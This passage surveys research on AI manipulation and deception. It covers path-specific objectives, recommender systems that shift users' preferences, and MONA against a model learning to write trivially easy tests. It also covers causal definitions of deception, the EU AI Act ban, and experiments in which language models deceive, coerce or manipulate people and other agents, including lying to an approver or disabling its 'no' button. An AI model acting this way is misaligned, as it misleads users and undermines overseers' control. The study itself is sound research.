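An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person will be on the path whatever it does. Under that assumption, pushing the person and taking the short way scores 0 and the long way scores 1, so the agent takes the long way.

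If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a clumsy version of this agent that takes a random action one time in ten. It sometimes barged by mistake and then used the clear path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. To score the agents by what a designer would want, they subtracted a penalty of 11 for barging. The ordinary agent then scores 10 − 11 = −1, the path-specific agent scores 1, and the clumsy path-specific agent scores 0.9. They admit that a designer who had thought of barging could have written the penalty directly, but the method is for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

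The example involves a person, but the protected variable is the person's physical position, not what anyone chooses. Every number would be the same if a crate blocked the path instead. The person never decides anything, and the agent has no way to ask them to move.

Suppose the agent could say "excuse me", and the person would step aside and leave the short way clear. With the person's position held at "on the path", the objective removes the benefit of moving the person by any means, so asking scores no better than barging. The agent would take the long way rather than ask. The objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

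### Ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article

Farquhar and colleagues' larger experiment uses a simulated recommendation site that Krueger and colleagues built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws some users, choosing loyal types more often, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The network gets a reward of 1 for each click, and each click makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see.

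Each recommender learns only to predict the next click, so it can't learn that changing people's tastes would make their later clicks easier to predict. But every ten steps, a procedure called *population-based training* replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. This favours recommenders whose users have become easier to predict, even if none was trained to make them so. Krueger and colleagues found that the procedure made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

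Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done with preferences at their natural value. They tried three definitions of the natural value: the starting preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would produce, and preferences in which each user's favourite topic grows slightly at each step.

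Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the version based on random recommendations doing slightly better. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift as the cosine distance between starting and current preferences, but don't give a percentage reduction. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

The drift slowed but didn't stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation makes users like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Removing the incentive to change preferences therefore leaves all the change caused by recommending articles that match them.

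*Context swapping*, an earlier remedy tried by Krueger and colleagues, had much the same trouble. It moves recommenders between copies of the site so that none stays long enough to benefit from the changes it causes. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, it slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and by then they were causing more drift.

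In the simulation, exposure creates interest by assumption, so the simulation can't show how much real recommenders change people. It is a fair comparison of the same system with and without the incentive, and the result looks sound on that narrower question.

### Who decides what is delicate

The simulation included two facts about people, their preferences and their loyalty. Farquhar and colleagues classed loyalty as robust state because they thought a site may fairly win it by giving good service. As they intended, loyalty changed at about the same rate with or without the new objective.

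However, Krueger and colleagues had included changes in a site's audience among their concerns. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. Its predictions then improve because its remaining readers are more predictable, even if no individual has changed their mind. If loyalty is in the robust part, a recommender is still free to improve its predictions by changing its audience in this way.

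But some delicate variables have nothing to do with anyone's mind. Farquhar and colleagues list the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid anyone to influence deliberately, and the code that calculates the agent's own reward, since an agent that altered the code could also remove any punishment for doing so. They also include performance measures that another system relies on. The distinction between robust and delicate variables therefore depends on what the designer is content for the agent to use. It doesn't match the distinction between things and people, and was never meant to.

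Farquhar and colleagues call this choice "a complicated ethical decision". It also depends on someone having drawn the right causal graph. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of incentive analysis descriptive, because it takes the graph as given and derives the agent's incentives from it. The analysis can't reveal an incentive to influence anyone the designer left out of the graph.

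The publishing example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the true reason and the lie work with probability 0.8 and 0.95, as before, and the approver would publish the file with probability 0.2 if the agent did nothing. Changing the setting or disabling the "no" button is certain to work. These are the scores when the designer protects different parts of the state:

| What the agent does | Nothing delicate | Approver's beliefs delicate | Beliefs and publishing controls delicate |
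|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gives the true reason | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tells the lie | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Changes the setting | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Disables the "no" button | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

If only the approver's beliefs are delicate, the agent gains nothing by talking to the approver, so it bypasses them. Paying the approver would also keep its value if the designer had modelled money as robust, even though payment works by changing what the approver wants to do. If the controls are delicate too, every route scores the same as doing nothing. The agent then has no reason either to lie or to avoid lying, and if it picks at random among equal scores, it will lie one time in five. Armstrong and Gorman point out that the whole approach removes an incentive towards bad policies without ruling them out.

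The true reason does no better than the lie in any column. Both work through the approver's beliefs, so protecting those beliefs removes the value of honest advice as well as deception. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly objects that objectives of this kind lose the benefit of AI helping people to improve their preferences beyond how they would have developed anyway. That may be an acceptable loss for a recommender of cat videos, but a tutor or an adviser would be useless without such influence.

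### Side effects and stability

Suppose the agent in the ice-cream example also has a bicycle. Riding along the bank gets it to the cone in time for a reward of 2, but knocks the person into the river on the way. The reward doesn't depend on where the person ends up, so holding their position fixed leaves the score at 2. The path-specific agent therefore rides, and the person ends up in the river, just as they would have if it had barged.

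The difference is that the person's fall isn't useful to the agent. Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent as one that does not intend to affect the delicate state. This fits the formal account in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its reward. Under definitions of manipulation that require this kind of intent, an agent without it would not be manipulating anyone, though it might still do a great deal of damage.

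Farquhar and colleagues accept this and add a third condition, that the delicate state be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They draw a similar distinction in computing, where making a user type out a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does nothing against an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit systems that resist accidents but not attacks.

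Whether people's minds are like the puzzle box is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. But they also point out that if the articles that most interest someone are the ones that would radicalise them, a recommender designed only to interest them will radicalise them too. Ward and colleagues likewise say that path-specific objectives don't help with echo chambers and filter bubbles.

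No number of good cases proves that a state is stable, because a single bad case would make it unstable. Farquhar and colleagues' own simulation is unstable by their definition, because random recommendations change preferences. They point out that several earlier methods relied on an unacknowledged assumption of stability, including methods that freeze a model of the user's preferences and use it to calculate the reward.

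The harm from side effects also depends on how many people a system reaches. A remark that slightly shifts one listener's opinion is part of ordinary life, and we would call that listener's beliefs stable. Shifting the opinions of a hundred million users just as slightly in the same direction could decide an election, even if the system never had an incentive to cause the shift.

### When protected facts leave traces elsewhere

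Armstrong and Gorman found a case where the agent may keep acting as if it still had the incentive. In their example from mobile games, a company can match a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. To prevent this, the designer protects the player's ranking of the weapons and has the agent predict purchases as if the ranking had stayed the same.

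The method works in the first version, where the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Losing to either sword teaches the player the same thing about using swords, but only losing to the flashy one changes the ranking. With the ranking held fixed, the agent predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent they meet, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy one.

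In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Watching an opponent use a mace raises the player's opinion of maces and also teaches them how to use one. The designer has protected the player's ranking of weapons but not their knowledge of how to use them. To score the match, the agent has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still thought it no better than a longsword. Its data includes no such player, because the ranking and the knowledge always change together.

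The agent could explain the past purchases equally well by the ranking or by the knowledge. The protection works if the agent attributes them to the ranking. If it instead attributes them to the knowledge, it predicts that players who face a mace will buy one even with their ranking held fixed, so it keeps arranging those matches. Better data might include a few players who learned about maces without coming to prefer them, but these players could be unusual, such as an artist who buys weapons for their looks, and the agent would then base its treatment of everyone on them.

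One of the researchers who developed the incentive test agreed in a reply that an agent without a control incentive may still influence the protected variable as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

This seems a serious difficulty for protecting minds in particular, because a change in a person's mind rarely affects only one variable. An approver who comes to trust an agent will also read its messages faster and stop copying in a colleague. If a designer protects "trust" but leaves reading speed in the robust part, the agent can change reading speed instead. Holtman observed that designers could keep splitting off and protecting such variables, but the agent would get steadily worse at its task.

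### Worlds that no experiment can produce

Even with the right variables, the score may be impossible to measure. Suppose a recommender persuades a user to subscribe to a newsletter, and the designer counts subscriptions as robust. The subscription brings clicks directly, which the agent may count, but it also changes the user's opinions, which the agent should ignore. Scoring the action requires measuring the clicks of a user who has subscribed but whose opinions have developed as if they hadn't.

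No experiment can put the same person in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl which implies that experiments alone can't determine the quantity they need, except for effects within a single time step. The quantity can be computed in a simulation, because a programmer can set the opinion to any value. Elsewhere the designer has to add assumptions or use an approximation. The designer must also be able to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard with beliefs.

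For recommenders, Everitt and colleagues suggested a practical substitute, which is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts. The model would learn how many clicks each post gets when users see it alone, so its predictions would leave out the effect of earlier posts. Holtman replied that this leaves very little usable data and may lead to much worse recommendations.

The substitute also has to stay separate from users' changing opinions. If a company retrains the click model every month on users whose opinions have changed, its predictions will reflect those changes, and a recommender that changes opinions will score higher the following month. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a related case in which one part of a system chooses actions and another part scores them. In a diagram of a single decision, the first part has no incentive to control the world, only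 to get a good score. But because training teaches the second part to predict real rewards, the first behaves as if it had that incentive.

### Removing the future instead of the person

The most developed later use of the incentive test protects a period of time rather than a part of the state. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is designed to stop agents from learning plans whose early steps secretly set up a high reward later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that raise the sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome.

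In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests that the experimenters had held back. It did better because MONA separated the two steps, so the model gained nothing in the first step by making the second one easier.

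Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove, using the same graphical test, that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards. This gives people some protection, because a lie the agent tells an approver on Monday gets no credit in training for approval the agent wins on Friday. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require anyone to list the delicate facts about the approver or predict how the approver's beliefs would have developed.

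This approach does require a person or another overseer to judge each step, and the agent has an incentive to influence that judgement. The proof shows this, because a chain of arrows still runs from the agent's action through the overseer's approval to the agent's reward. How the estimate is produced also matters. If overseers finish the task themselves and base their approval on the result, an agent that can nudge them towards a bad but well-rewarded choice has a reason to do so.

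MONA also can't prevent a chatbot from telling users what they already believe, since a single reply is enough to earn their approval. If the approver is also the overseer who rates Monday's message, the lie about the legal department may make the message look more useful, and the agent gets its reward on Monday.

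## What makes an influence on a person's choice manipulation?

Most definitions of manipulation are based on how an influence affects someone's reasoning, but they differ on whether it must also be hidden, intended or harmful. They distinguish the lie from the true reason in the publishing example much better than measures of power or impact do. However, nearly all of them assume that the target is someone who reasons, so they don't help identify the people in a model.

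### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss how an AI system might manipulate people without anyone designing it to. It could copy manipulative behaviour from training data such as novels, or learn to manipulate because people reward manipulation with clicks or approval. They describe four axes that definitions of manipulation can use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

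A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive with a causal influence diagram, though Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had done this for a language model. They add that a system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to do so, and that a system with random settings could, very rarely, manipulate someone by chance.

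On *intent*, they count a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious. Under one test they discuss, by Hal Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefits from it. Applying the test requires knowing what the system predicts, which is hard to determine for a language model. Another option is to change how the person reacts and see whether the system adapts. If the approver stops believing claims about the legal department and the agent switches to claims about the client, its influence looks planned.

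A definition that doesn't require intent would count a harmful message as manipulation even if a system tried it only once, at random, during training. But a definition that requires intent to manipulate may be too narrow. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Asking people about this is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say that the system influenced them. Carroll and colleagues still think manipulation probably requires covertness. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if the person doesn't.

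*Harm* means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so identifying it requires deciding what would otherwise have happened. A recommender could be compared with random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's site or no site at all. A definition that requires harm may also leave out manipulation that does some good. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations by relying on people's inertia. Some researchers would instead count all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

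In the publishing example, the agent has an incentive and an intent to change the approver's answer whether it uses the true reason, the lie, the payment or the disabled button. The file goes public in each case, so harm from publication doesn't distinguish them either. Covertness remains as a criterion, but the lie is only partly covert, because the approver can see that the agent is arguing for publication and is unaware only that the claim is false. An agent that gives the true reason may also be hiding that it earns a reward if the file goes public. Covertness therefore correctly separates the lie from the true reason only if the definition specifies which hidden facts matter.

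Hiding an influence seems to make it work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a language model for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they talked, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than other participants' did. Everyone talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show how much of this difference came from understanding the tactics and how much from a general distrust that would also have reduced an honest adviser's influence.

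### Hidden influence, bypassed reasoning and pressure

Philosophers have tried to say what manipulative tactics have in common. In the main example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons to give her. He might charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation.

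Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers deception and subtle framing but not nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice. For example, a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about both the nagging and its purpose.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal messages, if they worked as well as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics. It also wouldn't cover the lie in the publishing example, because the lie works through the approver's reasoning. The approver believes the legal department has cleared the file and sensibly concludes that they can publish it. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, but that includes graphic pictures of what smoking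 does to people and even dressing up for a job interview.

Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by arguing that manipulation makes a person respond badly to reasons by exploiting their ability to act on them. This account covers the lie but leaves open which reasons count, since what is best for the approver may differ from what is best for the company or the client.

A true statement may also be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon describes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Some people defend choosing the more persuasive wording because the surgeon has to put one figure first. The encyclopedia responds with the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded train but isn't thereby entitled to bump a rival job candidate out of the door. Similarly, an agent that gives its true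 reason has to word it somehow, but it could still choose the wording that best exploits the approver's biases.

*Trickery* accounts hold that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or misplaced guilt. Their defenders disagree about whether the state has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. Suppose the agent thinks that nobody in the legal department has opened the file, but tells the approver that the department has cleared it, which happens to be true. The agent has then manipulated the approver only if the manipulator's opinion is the standard.

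*Pressure* accounts cover cases where the manipulator penalizes refusal, but too mildly for it to count as coercion. For example, a doctor might let a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Most philosophers who defend this idea think pressure is only one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow, for example, defined manipulation as influencing someone either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why two such different methods both count as manipulation.

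Here is how these accounts would probably classify the five routes:

| What the agent does | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure or playing on a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the setting | No | No | No |
| Gives the true reason | Only if its hidden reward counts | No | No |
| Tells the lie | Yes, if the falsehood counts as hidden | Yes | No |
| Offers payment | No | No | Only if the approver is vulnerable |
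| Disables the "no" button | No | No | No, this is closer to coercion |

Whether the payment is manipulation depends on how badly the approver needs the money. Disabling the button fits Allen Wood's account of coercion, in which the coercer leaves someone only one acceptable choice. Changing the setting doesn't influence the approver's choice, because they never make one. So an agent whose only rule is against manipulation could still disable the button or change the setting, both of which take the decision away from the approver.

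### A causal definition of deception

Deception has a more exact definition than manipulation. Francis Rhys Ward and others developed one using causal graphs with several agents, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
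- T has a false belief about the proposition.
- S does not believe the proposition.

Under the definition, an agent's beliefs and intentions are inferred from its behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. It intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about, so it would be willing to choose another policy if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

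Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S chooses to defend or retreat, and T sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S earns 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

A weak S that retreats reveals its weakness, so T attacks and S earns 1. If it defends, it looks strong and earns 2, so S always defends. T can't do better than attacking only when S retreats, because an S that defends is strong nine times out of ten.

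When S is weak, it deceives T without saying anything, because all three conditions hold. T has a false belief, since it acts as though S were strong and would have attacked if it had known S was weak. S knows that it is weak. And S defends to prevent the attack, because it would retreat and earn 3 if T were certain not to attack.

In the publishing example, the lie is deception if the approver would have refused on learning that nobody in the legal department had opened the file. Saying the file is cleared without caring whether that's true also counts, because the agent would behave the same either way and so doesn't believe what it says. If the approver would have published the file anyway, they don't have a belief about the legal department in this behavioural sense, and the lie isn't deception. The other four routes don't require a false belief.

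This comes closer to a clean test than anything in the earlier sections, because it separates the lie from the true reason using only the agents' policies, rewards and information. But someone has to choose which proposition to check, so an agent tested only on claims about the legal department could still deceive the approver about the client. The test also doesn't distinguish between the true reason, the payment and the disabled button, since it labels all three "not deception".

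Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents. In their second game, T has to guess a number that only S can see, and S can send T a report. S usually gains when T guesses correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more by misleading T. A path-specific objective, which holds part of the world fixed when scoring an agent, removed all of S's influence on T, so S learned nothing. They also tried a *shield*, which checked each new policy for deception in every possible situation and rejected any that failed. With the shield, S learned to report the number honestly.

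So a definition of deception can allow honest reports that a ban on all influence would prevent. However, these games are tiny, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every situation may be intractable in realistic ones. The shield also has to start from a policy already known to be safe.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

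- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

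The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission issued its guidelines two days later. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding.

Of the four axes, the ban requires significant harm but not intent, since the effect is enough. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, who point out that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data even if its provider didn't intend it to. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. Lawful persuasion is exempt, and under *Recital 29* of the Act, common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

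The lie in the publishing example uses a deceptive technique and changes an informed decision, so its legality depends mostly on what the file contains. The ban wouldn't apply to a party invitation, but it might apply if publication exposed somebody's medical records. Giving the true reason would normally be lawful persuasion, though according to the guidelines even accurate information can mislead if presented in a distorting way. The disabled button is harder to classify, because the approver understands the decision but can't say no. Changing the setting doesn't distort anyone's behaviour.

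Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, objected that a draft of the ban protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants now without affecting what they do until much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the guidelines treat interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of the distortion.

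Regulators have given little indication of how they will apply these conditions. About a year after the EU AI Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### How often manipulation appears and how well it works

The EU ban requires both a manipulative technique and a harmful result, but experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that the two don't always occur together. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They ran nine studies covering public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India).

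Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards that argued mostly for one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in a particular direction. In one condition, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

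Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition or donate some of their bonus. The organisations and supplements were fictitious, and the experimenters told participants so at the end.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and 8.8% when they didn't. But on public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or actions. Both did better than the flip cards at changing opinions and getting people to sign petitions.

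In the investment studies, the manipulative instructions were better at strengthening existing opinions, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus. In the health studies, the manipulative instructions reversed more opinions than the other instructions or the flip cards did. Without them, the model was worse than the flip cards at strengthening existing opinions. Results from India usually differed from those in the UK and US.

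People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing, while attacks on outsiders and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with larger changes in belief. These are only correlations, and the model may have started appealing to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because it had no condition in which the model argued openly for its side. Akbulut and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call their measure of results *persuasive* efficacy. Even so, the experiment is good evidence against using one measurement for both manipulation and persuasive efficacy. Suppose two agents each win the approver's consent 80% of the time, one with sound arguments and the other with scare stories. A measure of how much each agent changes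 the approver's decisions will give them the same score.

### When the target is a machine

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested similar kinds of influence on a language model. It defines persuasion as giving the target information, arguments or framings that the target uses in its reasoning. Deception introduces falsehoods into that reasoning, and coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening or imposing penalties.

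Three of their five test environments closely resemble the publishing example. In each, one AI agent asks another to approve a data-processing proposal, a piece of code or a research report, and the request contains a flaw that gives the second agent a reason to refuse. The first agent had instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce the second, except in the baseline runs, where it had no instruction to influence it. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the baseline approval rate, averaged over the three environments.

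| Instruction | Runs where the agent attempted the tactic and broke no other instruction | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +17.7 | +18.9 |
| Deceive | +35.5 | +31.2 |
| Coerce | +15.0 | +5.7 |

Each increase may be partly due to persistence, because baseline runs ended at the first decision, whereas an agent instructed to influence could keep trying after a refusal. The gap between the two figures for coercion is largely due to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to coerce in 95% of its runs.

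In a fourth environment, two agents negotiated a meeting time. The first agent got the slot it wanted in 2.7% of baseline runs, 36.3% with persuasion, 53.5% with coercion and 69.7% with deception. But about 35% of the persuasion runs and 45% of the coercion runs ended without a meeting, compared with 13% for deception. In the fifth environment, a fellow research agent changed direction 21 percentage points more often with persuasion than in the baseline.

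The three tactics were hard to separate. In the approval environments, agents made false claims in 57% of persuasion runs, although their instructions forbade this, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The first column of the table excludes runs with detected false claims and still shows an increase of 17.7 points, so persuasion seems to have worked even without detected lies.

It was also unclear whether the threats themselves made the target comply. When the target approved a request after a threat, it never gave the threat as its reason. When it refused, it named the coercion 80% of the time and usually said that this had no bearing on its decision. Smith, Guo and colleagues suggest that the target may have responded only to the arguments, or that the arguments gave it a way to back down without appearing to. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, so they can't establish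 whether this was coercion under a definition that depends on why the target complied.

The definitions came mostly from work on people and states, and they needed little change to fit a machine. The main change was to coercion. A language model may not suffer from a penalty, so Smith, Guo and colleagues counted damage to things the target depends on, such as its tools and performance scores, as a penalty. Some of the threats were also against a named human. The rest of the definitions apply to any target that takes in information and chooses between options.

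The same is true of most of the other definitions. Carroll and colleagues describe their subject as influence on "humans (or other systems)", and T in the war game could be a general or a program. These definitions distinguish between ways of influencing a reasoner, whether or not the reasoner is a person. The EU ban does require a person, but only because the law names persons as the ones it protects. If a company replaced its human approver with a language model, an agent could tell the model the same lie and expose the same medical records. As Article 5(1)(a) is worded, the ban would apply only if the lie also distorted some person's behaviour.

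Even a simple program can seem to have beliefs under the causal definition. Suppose the approver wrote a filter to pass routine files automatically, and the agent labels a confidential file as routine. The filter acts as though the file were routine and would otherwise have held it back, which satisfies the behavioural test for belief. But the filter can't change its own policy, so by itself it isn't an agent and the mislabelling isn't deception. If the modeller treats the filter and the approver as one agent, the same act deceives a person.

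## Can a formal rule separate good advice from manipulation?

A formal rule can distinguish a lie from honest advice if someone supplies the facts. Nobody has found a formal rule that works when the influence changes what a person wants. Teachers, friends and cult recruiters all do this, and in each case the person may be glad of the change afterwards.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and others, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may also have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to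 eat well. Alice would end up content, but her earlier self might be horrified.

### A model in which rewards change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace it with a family of them, one for each *cognitive state* θ the person could be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The result is a *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, which consists of:

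- states *s* and actions *a*, as before
- a set of cognitive states θ
- a probability *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) that action *a* leads to state *s*′ and cognitive state θ′
- a reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each cognitive state

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the AI can change the person's mind as well as the rest of the world. Each cognitive state has a reward function that rates everything the AI might do, even what it does while the person is in a different cognitive state. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

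In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him go back to his natural state. The two Bobs rate the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, starting with natural Bob, the totals depend on who does the rating:

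| Policy | Natural Bob rates every step | Converted Bob rates every step | Bob rates each step as he then is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 300 | 100 |

In the last column, the first conspiracy theory subtracts 100 from the total and each later one adds 100. Over *H* steps, always showing them gives −100 + 100(*H* − 1), and never showing them gives 10*H*. With two steps, leaving Bob alone gives the higher total, 20 to 0. With three or more, converting him does, and over twenty steps the difference is 1,800 to 200.

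Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the AI can get more reward per step from the changed person than from the unchanged one, and it plans far enough ahead, then scoring each step by the person's reward function at that time favours changing the person.

Adding the ratings assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute. If converted Bob's points were worth a tenth as much, each later conspiracy theory would add 10, the same as doing nothing, and the AI would never make up for the first loss of 100.

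### Eight ways to decide whose opinion counts

The paper compares eight objectives, each of which picks out whose ratings the AI should maximise.

| Objective | Whose rating counts | What the AI does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him, given at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps a converted Bob converted |
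| Natural shifts reward | The person's as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how their mind develops | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Leaves natural Bob alone, but keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state, which the designer picks | Depends on the designer's choice |
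| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become; each must rate the result at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to influence people. Even over a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, because Bob does the rating afterwards, with whatever preferences he then has. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, since people rate answers after reading them. Such training may therefore teach a chatbot to win approval by flattery or by hiding information. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are closer to real-time reward.

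Maximising people's initial reward can lock them into opinions they would otherwise have outgrown, even though it looks safer. It can also push them away from the opinions they started with. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and he will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that maximises Derek's initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, though by then he rates every step at −10.

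Natural shifts reward is the closest of the eight to the path-specific objectives that hold delicate variables at their undisturbed values. It gives the same wrong result for Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Myopic reward fails with clickbait, which pleases users now but makes them distrust the site later, after the period that the reward covers.

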